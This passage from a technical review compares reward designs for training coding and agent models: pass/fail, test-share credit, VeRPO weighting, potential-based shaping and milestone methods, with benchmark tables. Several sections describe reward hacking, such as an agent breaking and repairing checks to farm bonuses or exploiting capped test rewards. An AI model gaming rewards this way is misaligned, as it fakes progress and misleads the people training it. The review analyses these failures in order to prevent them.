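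Their method, VeRPO, also divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty. If $\rho_j$ is the fraction of the model's programs that pass test $j$, the weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

The numerator gives more weight to harder tests. $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests with pass rates near $\rho_j$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. In the example, an easy test now has a weight of 0.0015 and a hard one 0.067. Program A scores about 0.14 and program B 0.41.

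It's debatable whether B deserves to win, since it fails half of the easy tests. In a second, more convincing example, both programs pass 90 easy tests, and B also passes the only hard one. Weighting tests by difficulty alone still leaves B below the group's average, with an advantage of −0.21, so training discourages the program that made progress. With VeRPO's weights, B's advantage is +0.53.

VeRPO applies these weights to every attempt at a problem. It then adds a pass/fail reward for the final program, reduced by 5% for each attempt the model used. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training with up to four attempts per problem.

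| Reward used in training | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 91.2 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Plain share of tests | 91.7 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| VeRPO, weighted tests only | 92.3 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| VeRPO, pass/fail part only | 91.6 | 61.6 | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| VeRPO, both parts | 93.1 | 62.5 | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

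The plain share did worse than pass/fail on three of the five benchmarks, even though it left fewer groups without a signal. More signal therefore doesn't help if it rewards passing the wrong tests. The full VeRPO method beat pass/fail on all five, by 8.8 points on Codeforces. However, 3.1 of those points came without partial credit, from VeRPO's pass/fail part, which reduces the reward for extra attempts. Across six benchmarks, VeRPO led pass/fail by an average of 3.1 points with several attempts and 1.3 points with one. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points on average.

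These are short problems with about 100 tests each, and every attempt is a complete program. Wang and colleagues distinguish them from agent work in a repository. On a long task with 20 checks and eight runs, the estimates of $\rho_j$ would be rough, and a check that no run passes would still contribute nothing, however large its weight. The warning about the plain share applies to agent tasks more readily than the size of the gains does, because agent tasks can also have many tests for one easy requirement and few for a hard one.

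### Rubrics scored by a model

A program can't test some qualities, such as whether a research report answers its question. For these, developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge model applies to the result. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the judge for research reports marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, while fixed rules check code.

An executed check gives the same answer whenever it inspects the same state, as long as the sandbox works. A judge reads a description or a document, so its verdict can change between readings or depend on style. *GLM-5* compares three kinds of reward. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned models that output a single score give scores that vary little, but the model being trained can exploit them with superficial patterns. Judges that write out an evaluation are harder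 to exploit but less consistent.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model with scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With several attempts per problem, training collapsed after about 190 steps, while both test-based methods remained stable. This is one reward model on one kind of task, but it illustrates how a reward model can fail once the programs it scores differ from those it was trained on.

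A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. If runs satisfy 90% of the criteria, a judge that always answers "satisfied" is right 90% of the time but gives every run the same score, so the agent learns nothing from group-relative training. *AgentOmnia* (2026) argues more generally that average accuracy can hide the errors that matter for training, and it compares candidate judges on five measures. It then converts the rubric results to 0 or 1, so using a rubric doesn't always mean giving partial credit.

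*SWE-World* (2026) describes a judge model that predicts test results without running the tests. The model reads the agent's code and the tests, writes a predicted test report, and then gives a pass/fail reward. Developers can train agents without building a container for every repository, and they can inspect the predicted report for errors. However, the code may behave differently when it is run.

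Executed checks are also sometimes wrong. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, traces wrong verifier results on 6% to 7% of samples to incorrect sandbox settings. The wrong results in effect reversed the rewards. After repairs, the error rate fell below 1%.

### What developers report using

Several 2026 reports on agent models and their training data describe a pass/fail reward. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team uses the result of each task's evaluation script directly as the reward. The team first removes tasks that the untrained model finds too easy or too hard, which avoids many groups of attempts that would give no training signal. *Tmax* (2026) trains terminal agents on 13,565 tasks and rewards only the outcome. Whether partial credit is possible depends partly on how the tasks are built. When Yang and colleagues used a version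 of the Tmax tasks for T1, they had to use pass/fail because the verifiers reported no results for individual checks.

Other reports are less specific about the formula. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) bases rewards for software agents on compilation and unit tests. GLM-5's developers say they use pass/fail rewards for reasoning tasks, including maths and code, but they define the reward for agent tasks only as a general function of the task and the run.

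Kuaishou combines the two approaches. A KAT-Coder run gets the main part of the reward only if every new and old test passes. Failed runs can earn credit based on the share of unit tests they pass, and any run can lose some credit for inefficient or abnormal behaviour.

*Maco-RL* (2026) uses different rules for different kinds of task. A software change across several files earns 1 if all required tests pass and 0 otherwise. Another rule takes a task score between 0 and 1 and raises any score of 0.70 or more to 1. The next table applies the formulas to migration runs that break no old tests.

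| Formula | 10 of 20 checks | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of checks, or count divided by 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Tencent's earlier rule | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1 |
| SecureCodeRL's ladder | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Full reward from a score of 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Under the 0.70 rule, a migration that passes 14 checks earns as much as a complete one. If every run in a group passes at least 14, they all get the same reward, and training can't favour the runs that completed the migration.

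## How do milestone rewards work, and when do they change the goal?

Suppose the developer of the billing migration gives a bonus of 0.05 each time one of the 20 new checks goes from failing to passing, and adds 1 if the whole migration succeeds. An agent that finishes the job earns 1 in bonuses and 1 for success, for a total of 2. But an agent that has passed 10 checks can make one fail by deleting a line of code, then restore the line and earn another 0.05. After 31 rounds of this it has 2.05, more than it would get for finishing. Each round takes two turns, so 31 rounds fit easily in a run of 200 turns.

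Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

Giving each bonus only once stops the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which runs the agent prefers. For example, an agent that passes a check keeps the bonus even if it later makes that check fail permanently. A rule from 1999 gives a firmer guarantee against such changes.

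### Rewarding the change in a progress score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a progress score for every state of the task, which they call a potential and write as $\Phi$. On top of the task's normal reward, the agent gets

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action and $s'$ is the state after it. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. This method is called potential-based shaping.

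For the migration, let $\Phi$ be the share of the 20 checks that pass. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), repairing a check adds 0.05 to the total reward and breaking one subtracts 0.05, so breaking a check and then repairing it gives no net reward.

The proof adds up these rewards over a run of $T$ turns:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

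In this telescoping sum, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting score $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every run of the task. The final term is zero if the developer sets the score to zero when the run ends. In a run that never ends, it fades to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the score is bounded. Shaping then adds the same constant to the total reward of every way of behaving, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best.

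*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of imperfect behaviours. The guarantee for progressive point matching doesn't cover that ranking.

With discounting, a single turn in a loop can still earn a positive reward. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that has passed 10 checks earns −0.0545 for breaking one and +0.045 for repairing it on the next turn. Doing nothing for those two turns earns −0.005 each turn. Once the second turn's reward is discounted, both pairs of turns total −0.00995. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the rewards for individual steps around a loop, which may be positive, from the agent's total reward, which no agent can raise by looping.

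Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of reward shaping to rewards without this form. They also proved that if the developer knows nothing about how actions change the state or what the task rewards, this is essentially the only kind of added reward for moving between states that is sure to preserve the best behaviour.

### How milestone credit turns into partial credit

The guarantee depends on whether the developer resets the score $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the run. With no discounting and a starting score of zero, a migration run earns progress credit equal to its share of passed checks as it works, plus 1 if it succeeds. Resetting $\Phi$ takes the progress credit back at the end; otherwise, the agent keeps it.

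| Migration run | Progress credit during the run | Total with reset | Total without reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 checks | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 19 of 20 checks | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 20 of 20 checks | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the reset, the total equals the pass/fail reward, but without it the milestone credit adds up to partial credit, which changes the goal. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) states the general result for runs of limited length: the total includes the score of the last state, which depends on what the agent did, so maximising the total differs from maximising the original reward.

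The more weight the progress score has, the more it changes the goal. Suppose the agent can choose between a cautious approach that always passes 19 checks and a bold rewrite that passes all 20 with probability $q$ and otherwise none. Under pass/fail reward, the rewrite is better whenever it has any chance of success. Without the reset, the cautious approach earns 0.95 and the rewrite earns $2q$ on average, so the rewrite is better only if its chance of success is above 47.5%. If the developer multiplies the progress score by 0.2, this threshold falls to about 16%.

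*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that the reset gives every run that misses the goal the same total. Plain GRPO compares only totals, so it again gets no signal from a group in which every run fails. The paper's shaping method keeps the final score, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. A developer who wants totals to rank failed runs by progress has to reward progress itself.

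With the reset, shaping can still change how training divides credit among turns. From a turn with progress score $\Phi(s_t)$ onwards, the remaining reward is the final pass/fail result minus $\Phi(s_t)$. T1 calculates its advantage the same way, but subtracts a critic's prediction instead of a progress score, so a progress score that preserves the goal works like a handwritten critic. In a failed migration, actions taken before any check passed get 0, and actions taken after 10 checks passed get −0.5. The later actions are penalized more because they led to failure from a better position.

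One-time bonuses fit the same formula. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that $\Phi$ can depend on the run's whole history so far. If $\Phi$ is the share of checks that have ever passed, each increase is a one-time bonus for passing a check for the first time. These bonuses preserve the goal if the agent loses them all at the end of the run. Otherwise they amount to partial credit for every check the agent ever passed, including those it later broke.

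### Where the guarantee weakens in practice

The score has to be reset however the run ends. If the developer resets it only when the agent submits its work, an agent stuck at 19 checks earns 0 by submitting and 0.95 by waiting for the time limit. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the fix, which is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every run.

Progress scores cancel in the sum only if the score added when the agent reaches a state equals the score subtracted on the next turn. Suppose a judge model rates a half-finished migration at 0.50 when the agent reaches it and at 0.45 when the next turn begins. The agent gains 0.05 without doing anything. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that a score may change over time without changing the best behaviour, as long as the next turn subtracts the value that was added on arrival.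 The same paper reports that an established way of turning arbitrary advice into a potential can change the best behaviour. A later method avoids this by shrinking the added reward to zero by the end of training.

GRPO normalises advantages within each group of runs, so giving the progress score a small weight does not reduce its influence when every run in the group fails. Suppose a developer weights the final progress score at only 0.1 so that success matters most. Eight runs fail, seven after passing 10 checks and one after passing 11. The last run's reward is only 0.005 higher, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is +2.65, as large as that of the only successful run in a group of eight under pass/fail reward. Any other positive weight would give the same advantage.

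### How current methods find milestones

Four methods from 2026 identify milestones in different ways. BEACON, from the milestone study by Wang and colleagues, uses hand-written rules about the environment. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a list of milestones for each task. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones from the situations that successful runs pass through. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs the task's tests while the agent works.

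| Method | Test tasks | Longest run allowed | Does undoing a milestone cost the credit for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | Household game, online shopping, science experiments | 30, 15 and 30 turns | No |
| Adaptive Milestone Reward | Phone apps | 20 turns in training | No |
| MileGPO | Household game, online shopping | 50 and 30 turns | No |
| SWE-MILE | Fixing software issues, writing whole repositories | 200 and 500 turns | Yes |

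Most of these tasks are short. In the household game, Wang and colleagues completed a training step, including 128 runs and the update, in about four minutes. SWE-MILE's training runs averaged 47 turns and about six minutes on software issues, and 112 turns and 29 minutes on whole repositories.

### Fixed credit for each milestone

In the household game, BEACON identifies milestones from the environment's replies, such as a message that the agent has finished heating an object. On the shopping site, it treats page changes that lead towards the right product as milestones. The science environment reports subgoals itself.

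The method cuts each run into segments that end at milestones. If the agent reaches a milestone at turn $t_k$, an action at turn $t$ in the segment before it earns

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}} \cdot 0.95^{\,t_k - t}$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is a fixed milestone reward. The action that reaches the milestone earns the most, and earlier ones earn less. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing.

On its own, this rule would favour slow runs. If the milestone reward is 1, a run that takes 10 turns to reach the milestone collects 8.0 and one that takes 4 turns collects 3.7. BEACON therefore compares the runs that reached the same milestone and subtracts their average reward per turn from each action's reward. For these two runs, the average is 0.865, so the advantages add up to −0.62 in the slow segment and +0.25 in the fast one.

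BEACON adds this segment advantage to the usual GRPO advantage from the pass/fail result. The segment advantage compares only what happened up to the milestone, so a later mistake can't lower it. In one failed household run, GRPO gave every action an advantage of −2.50, while BEACON gave the actions that reached milestones +0.51 and still penalised the errors.

Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method:

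| Success rate after training | Household game | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with pass/fail reward | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| BEACON without the pass/fail part | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| BEACON with credit only for the milestone action | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| BEACON with equal credit throughout a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |

On the longest household tasks, those whose shortest solution takes more than seven steps, BEACON reached 92.9% and GRPO 53.5%. These figures match those for a single task type, in which the agent has to find and move two objects. All results come from one random seed and 128 test episodes, so small differences between variants mean little. The gap between BEACON and GRPO is too large for chance in the test episodes to explain, and it also appeared with a 7-billion-parameter model.

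The variant that rewards only milestones changes the goal, and in the household game it did far worse than pass/fail reward alone. Wang and colleagues explain that milestone credit by itself can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On the shopping site, the same variant beat pass/fail reward by 11 points, because the milestones there lead more directly to a correct purchase. Including the final result in the reward therefore matters most where an agent can reach milestones without getting closer to finishing the task.

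The choice of milestones also matters. When Wang and colleagues cut the runs at five random points instead, success in the household game was 74.2%, barely above GRPO. When they hid half of the real milestones, success was 82.8%, so a developer can miss many milestones and still benefit.

### Milestones from successful runs

Writing rules by hand requires knowing the environment. Adaptive Milestone Reward, which trains agents to operate phone apps, instead has the language model GPT-4o read a successful run and list its key steps, such as clicking the search button. When a later run succeeds by a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.

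During training, a small text model compares the description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If the similarity exceeds 0.75, the milestone counts as reached and the method moves on to the next one, so the agent can't earn credit for the same milestone twice. But the text model doesn't check the state of the phone, so a matching description can earn credit even if the action had no effect. On 500 human-labelled pairs, the text model was right 81.3% of the time. GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time but took 780 seconds, compared with 11 for the text model.

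In a successful run, only the turns that reach a milestone get extra credit. In a failed run, every turn gets credit for the share of milestones the run reached, and the milestone turns get a bonus. All milestone credit has a starting weight of 0.3. At that weight, if a failed run reaches three of four milestones, each of its turns gets 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 before any bonus, even a turn that did nothing. For failed runs, the method therefore mostly gives partial credit, repeated at every turn.

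With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method raised success on the 116 tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark from 32.8% to 44.0%. Training with pass/fail reward instead raised it to 39.7%, which is five fewer tasks. On the hard tasks, the method scored 19.0% and pass/fail 9.5%, a difference of only two tasks if, as the percentages suggest, there were 21 hard tasks. Training with a GPT-4o reward for every step, without milestones, gave 36.2% overall.

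When Zheng and colleagues raised the weight on milestone credit to 0.9, performance fell, probably because the milestones began to outweigh success. By default, the weight shrinks by 1% per epoch (one round of training), but it is still about 0.07 after 150 epochs, so the milestone credit never disappears. Keeping the weight constant did no clear harm. Agents trained with fixed milestone lists written by people scored 41.4% on AndroidWorld, below those trained with the revised lists, but did slightly better on a second benchmark. In a case study with a fixed list, the agent gradually left the expected route and stopped triggering the later milestones.

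MileGPO finds milestones without a language model. It merges all runs of a task into a map of situations and the actions that connect them, then looks for situations that successful runs visit more often than failed ones. For example, if four of eight runs succeed, and all four are among the five that opened a certain drawer, the success rate is 80% after opening the drawer and 50% overall. Opening the drawer therefore gets a high score as a milestone. Situations that only failed runs visit can count as traps, especially if the agent keeps returning to them.

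Qian and colleagues turn these into two potentials, which measure how close the agent is to a milestone and to a trap, but they count only increases. The agent earns credit for moving towards a milestone and is not penalised for moving away, unless that leads towards a trap. The bicycle reward has the same flaw, and Qian and colleagues state that their rule is not the kind of shaping that preserves the best behaviour. Their method limits the damage by comparing each action with the alternatives that other runs tried in the same situation, and by also using the final result of each run.

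In the household game, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MileGPO solved 94.6% of tasks in unfamiliar settings, compared with 91.5% for GraphGPO, the method MileGPO extends. GraphGPO scores an action by how few steps the resulting situation is from success, so it often can't distinguish between actions that lead equally close to success. On the shopping site, MileGPO scored 78.6%. GraphGPO scored 74.8% when Qian and colleagues reran it, but its developers had reported 78.7%, so MileGPO's advantage there is uncertain. Without its checks for reliability and local progress, MileGPO treated all candidate milestones as equally good and did worse than GraphGPO on both tasks.

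Both methods need successful runs. Adaptive Milestone Reward has no list of milestones until the agent first solves a task, and MileGPO finds no milestones in a group where every run fails. They can help an agent succeed more often, but they don't help with a task it has never completed.

*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent set its own subgoals but gives no credit for reaching them. It only penalises clear errors, such as a subgoal that names an object the agent hasn't seen, or repeating an action that produces the same reply. The agent can't earn credit by inventing easy subgoals, but it also gets no reward for partial progress.

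### Test results as the progress score

SWE-MILE comes closest to potential-based shaping, and its tasks are the longest. It combines two progress scores for software issues. One, the navigation score, tracks whether the agent has found the relevant files, which are labeled in the training data in advance, for example from the reference solution. A file counts 0.2 once its name appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The score keeps the highest value for each file, so reading a file again adds nothing.

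The verification score uses the tests:

$$\Phi^{\text{ver}} = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b > 0] - 0.5\,b$$

Here $p$ is the share of new checks that pass and $b$ is the share of old tests the agent has broken. This penalty is much milder than a gate. If the migration agent breaks one of 100 old tests, the score falls by 0.105, about as much as if it failed two more of the 20 new checks.

The combined score is 0.05 times the navigation score plus 0.2 times the verification score, and each turn's reward is the change in that score. Breaking the old test gives a reward of −0.021, and repairing it gives +0.021. SWE-MILE also passes some credit back to earlier turns, since a good edit often depends on an earlier search. The turn just before a gain gets 18% of it, and the share shrinks by a tenth with each further turn back. If the agent breaks a test and repairs it on the next turn, the breaking action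 still has a credit of about −0.017, so training discourages it.

SWE-MILE changes the goal only slightly, because it doesn't reset the score at the end. The changes in the score over a run add up to at most 0.25, while success is worth 1. Cui and colleagues also avoid the rescaling problem by comparing each run's pass/fail result with the average of the other runs, without dividing by a standard deviation, and then adding the progress credit unscaled. When they varied the weights, performance first rose and then fell, and too much weight on the tests did the most harm.

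They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,952 software issues:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Turns per run | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| GRPO with pass/fail reward | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| SWE-MILE without progress credit | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |
| SWE-MILE without the test score | 60.7% | 96.4 | 35.8% | 95.7 |
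| SWE-MILE without the file score | 62.0% | 87.3 | 38.0% | 87.8 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

Comparing SWE-MILE with and without progress credit best isolates the effect of that credit. It added 4.4 and 4.6 points and cut turns by about 30%. Cui and colleagues report each method's best score from several checkpoints (saved versions of the model), so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

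For software issues, Cui and colleagues discard groups in which every run failed and try the task again later. Progress credit therefore produced these gains only by dividing credit better within groups that contained both successes and failures.

In whole-repository tasks, the agent starts with an almost empty project, and the verifier can contain more than a thousand tests. The progress score is the number of tests that pass, and each turn earns 0.1 times the change in that score. To prevent huge rewards, Cui and colleagues count at most 3 tests gained or 6 lost per turn. With this limit, the rewards no longer always add up to 0.1 times the overall change in the score. An agent that breaks 30 tests in one turn loses 0.6. If it then repairs them three at a time over ten turns, it earns 3.0, for a net gain of 2.4 with the same tests passing as before.

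An agent would learn this trick only if training credited the first, destructive turn with enough of the later gains. SWE-MILE passes back too little of those gains, so the destructive turn still ends up at about −0.25. The results also show no sign of such loops. With a 35-billion-parameter model, SWE-MILE scored 33.1 on NL2Repo-Bench and used 90 turns per run, while GRPO scored 28.0 and used 124.

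SWE-MILE uses a second sandbox to get test results during a run. Whenever the agent takes an action that changes the repository, the second sandbox repeats that action and runs the tests while the agent continues. On software issues, this added only about two seconds per run. On whole repositories, an average run needed about 27 rounds of testing at 309 seconds each, or 2.3 hours of testing for 29 minutes of work by the agent. Cui and colleagues ran four extra sandboxes in parallel for each run and let the tests finish while other runs continued.

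The computation required grows with both the number of edits and the length of the test suite, so it could become a serious obstacle on tasks that take many hours. The method also requires that repeating an action produces the same result, which is usually true for files in a sandbox but not for a live website or an email the agent has already sent.

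## Which reward produces more completed tasks in direct comparisons?

An experiment isolates the effect of a reward only if it keeps the model, the tasks and the training method the same. In the SWE-MILE and BEACON experiments, which did this, adding milestone credit beat pass/fail reward alone. Most other matched comparisons test partial credit at the end of the run, and their results are much closer. (The T1 project trained agents with both pass/fail and graded rewards, but those runs differ in more than the reward.)

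### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip by searching a database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A program checks the finished plan against two groups of rules. The commonsense rules require, for example, a sensible route and no repeated restaurants. The hard constraints, such as a budget or a wish to avoid flying, come from the user's request. A plan succeeds only if it meets every rule in both groups.

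All four rewards arrive at the end of the run:

- The **graded sum** adds up the share of rules the plan meets in each group, a point for each group it meets in full, and a point for success.
- The **semi-sparse** reward leaves out the shares and keeps the other points.
- The **pass/fail** reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
- The **schedule** uses the graded sum for the first two passes through the training tasks, the semi-sparse reward for the next two and pass/fail for the last.

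A plan that meets all the commonsense rules but only three of the user's four constraints gets 2.75 from the graded sum, 1 from the semi-sparse reward and 0 from pass/fail.

Before reinforcement learning, each model learned to imitate 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model. These runs averaged 9.2 tool calls. Each model then trained on 1,000 new requests using GRPO with groups of eight runs. The table gives the success rate on 1,000 test requests.

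| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Graded sum | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Pass/fail | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Schedule | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need a schedule, that the 7-billion-parameter model does best with the graded sum, and that pass/fail alone is never the best choice. Most of the gaps are too small to support this. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ requests, the standard error of the difference is about

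$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 requests, this error is about 2.2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps above roughly 4 points. Only two of the 18 pairings in the table have a gap that large. The schedule beat the semi-sparse reward by 4.8 points on the smallest model, and the graded sum beat the schedule by 5.8 points on the largest. Chance alone would produce about one such gap in 18 comparisons. Testing every model on the same requests probably makes the true error somewhat smaller, but the formula also ignores differences between training runs, and the table has only one trained model per cell.

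The graded sum and pass/fail never differ by more than 1.9 points, and pass/fail is slightly ahead on the smallest model. Training with either reward roughly tripled the largest model's success rate and raised the smallest model's almost fivefold, so the choice of reward mattered far less than the training itself.

Training on the graded sum mainly improved the plans that failed. With 7 billion parameters, 87.4% of plans met all the commonsense rules after training on the graded sum, compared with 78.3% after pass/fail training, a gap well beyond chance. But most of the additional plans broke one of the user's constraints. The share of plans that met every commonsense rule and still failed was 24.6% with the graded sum and 17.4% with pass/fail.

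Imitation training helps to explain why pass/fail reward kept up. Before imitation, the three models succeeded on at most 0.1% of requests, and at that rate 99% of groups of eight attempts give no signal under pass/fail reward. After imitation, the smallest model succeeded on 6.9%. If each model succeeded equally often on every request, 56% of the smallest model's groups and 17% of the largest model's would give no signal. The experiment therefore compares rewards for models that can already do the task occasionally.

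Other choices affected the results more than the reward did. Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 25.9% of the test requests when trained only on hard requests, and on 49.9% when trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard ones. Both runs used the schedule, so starting with partial credit did not make up for the missing easy requests. For the smallest model, replacing GRPO with either of two methods designed to improve exploration or filter out uninformative groups raised success from 30.1% to about 37%.

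### Does the reward affect other tasks?

Wu and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven sets of factual questions that the models hadn't trained on and had to answer by searching Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% after imitation. Further training on travel planning with the semi-sparse reward raised this to 42.9%. Every other reward lowered it, to 41.1% with the schedule, 38.7% with pass/fail and 36.7% with the graded sum. The semi-sparse reward beat the graded sum on all seven sets.

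Their explanation is that a very detailed reward fits the model too closely to travel planning. That may account for the graded sum, but pass/fail is the least detailed of the four rewards and it also lowered the model's score by 3.2 points. The pattern also changes with model size, as the schedule gave the worst average of the four rewards at 1.5 billion parameters (16.9%) and the best at 3 billion (35.0%). The results show that a reward can raise success on the training task while making the agent worse at something else, but not that more detailed rewards generally do this.

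### Where pass/fail won

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares pass/fail reward with a reward based on the share of tests passed. The model writes each program in one attempt and can't revise it, so these are not agent tasks. But the comparison is unusually thorough, covering three models and two training methods, with 16 programs per problem and 768 updates in each training run.

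The second method, RLOO, compares each program's reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, unlike GRPO. The table shows the percentage of 403 test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and method | One attempt: pass/fail | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: pass/fail | 16 attempts: share of tests |
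|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards are practically tied except on Qwen3-4B, where pass/fail leads by 2.2 points. With 16 attempts, pass/fail leads by about 2 points in all four rows. The leads are small, but their consistency suggests that partial credit slightly narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Partial credit also didn't make many new problems solvable. In the first row, the two trained models had the same outcome on 97% of the 3,521 training problems, and each solved about 50 that the other didn't.

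Partial credit sped up learning at the start of the GRPO run, but pass/fail caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest the lead was larger with GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between partly correct programs when complete successes are rare.

The problem was what the scores measured, not a lack of signal. Among the groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. But the share of tests passed can be higher for a program that is further from a full solution. A brute-force program can pass most tests and fail only on large inputs, although fixing it would require a different algorithm. A program with the right algorithm and one small mistake can fail most tests. When no program in a group was fully correct, the partly correct ones pushed the model in different directions,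 and much of their effect cancelled out.

Giving harder tests more weight didn't help. The model trained this way solved 40.4% of problems with one attempt and 55.3% with 16, both slightly worse than with pass/fail. VeRPO, which did beat pass/fail on similar problems, also corrected for the number of tests at each level of difficulty and let the model revise its programs.

### Moving from partial credit to pass/fail

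A reward schedule starts with partial credit, which is meant to provide a signal early in training, and ends by rewarding only complete success. In the code-generation study, Li and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed for the first 256 updates and used pass/fail for the remaining 512. The model solved 40.6% of problems with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% when trained with pass/fail throughout.

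The travel-planning schedule had the highest success rate with the two smaller models and the lowest with the largest. Its leads of 1.1 and 3.3 points over pass/fail, and its 3.9-point deficit with the largest model, could all be due to chance, so neither experiment shows that a schedule reliably beats using pass/fail from the start. In both experiments, the model could already solve some tasks when training began. A schedule should help most when the model can't yet solve any, provided that partial credit gets it to complete some tasks before the switch to pass/fail.

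### Tiered rewards for machine-learning engineering

In a machine-learning-engineering task, the agent gets a dataset and writes a program that trains a model on it to make predictions. Many of these tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, so a benchmark can award the agent a bronze, silver or gold medal based on where its predictions would have ranked among the human competitors' entries.

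Running one program on the original tasks took more than three minutes on average, which was too slow for the many runs that training requires. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 848 small tasks on which a program took about 14 seconds. Their system, SandMLE, allowed the agent up to 20 turns per run and used groups of four runs.

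The SandMLE reward gives up to 0.1 for correct formatting of the agent's turns and 0.3 for a valid submission file. It adds 0.1 for reaching the median score, 0.2 for bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. The verifier applies these tiers to the final submission, so they are partial credit at the end of the run, although the researchers call them milestones. The sparse alternative gives up to 0.1 for formatting and 0.9 for gold.

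The test consisted of 22 real Kaggle tasks. The table shows on how many of them each model won any medal.

| Model size | Untrained | Sparse reward | Tiered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) |
| 14 billion | 4 (18.2%) | 4 (18.2%) | 5 (22.7%) |
| 30 billion | 3 (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 6 (27.3%) |

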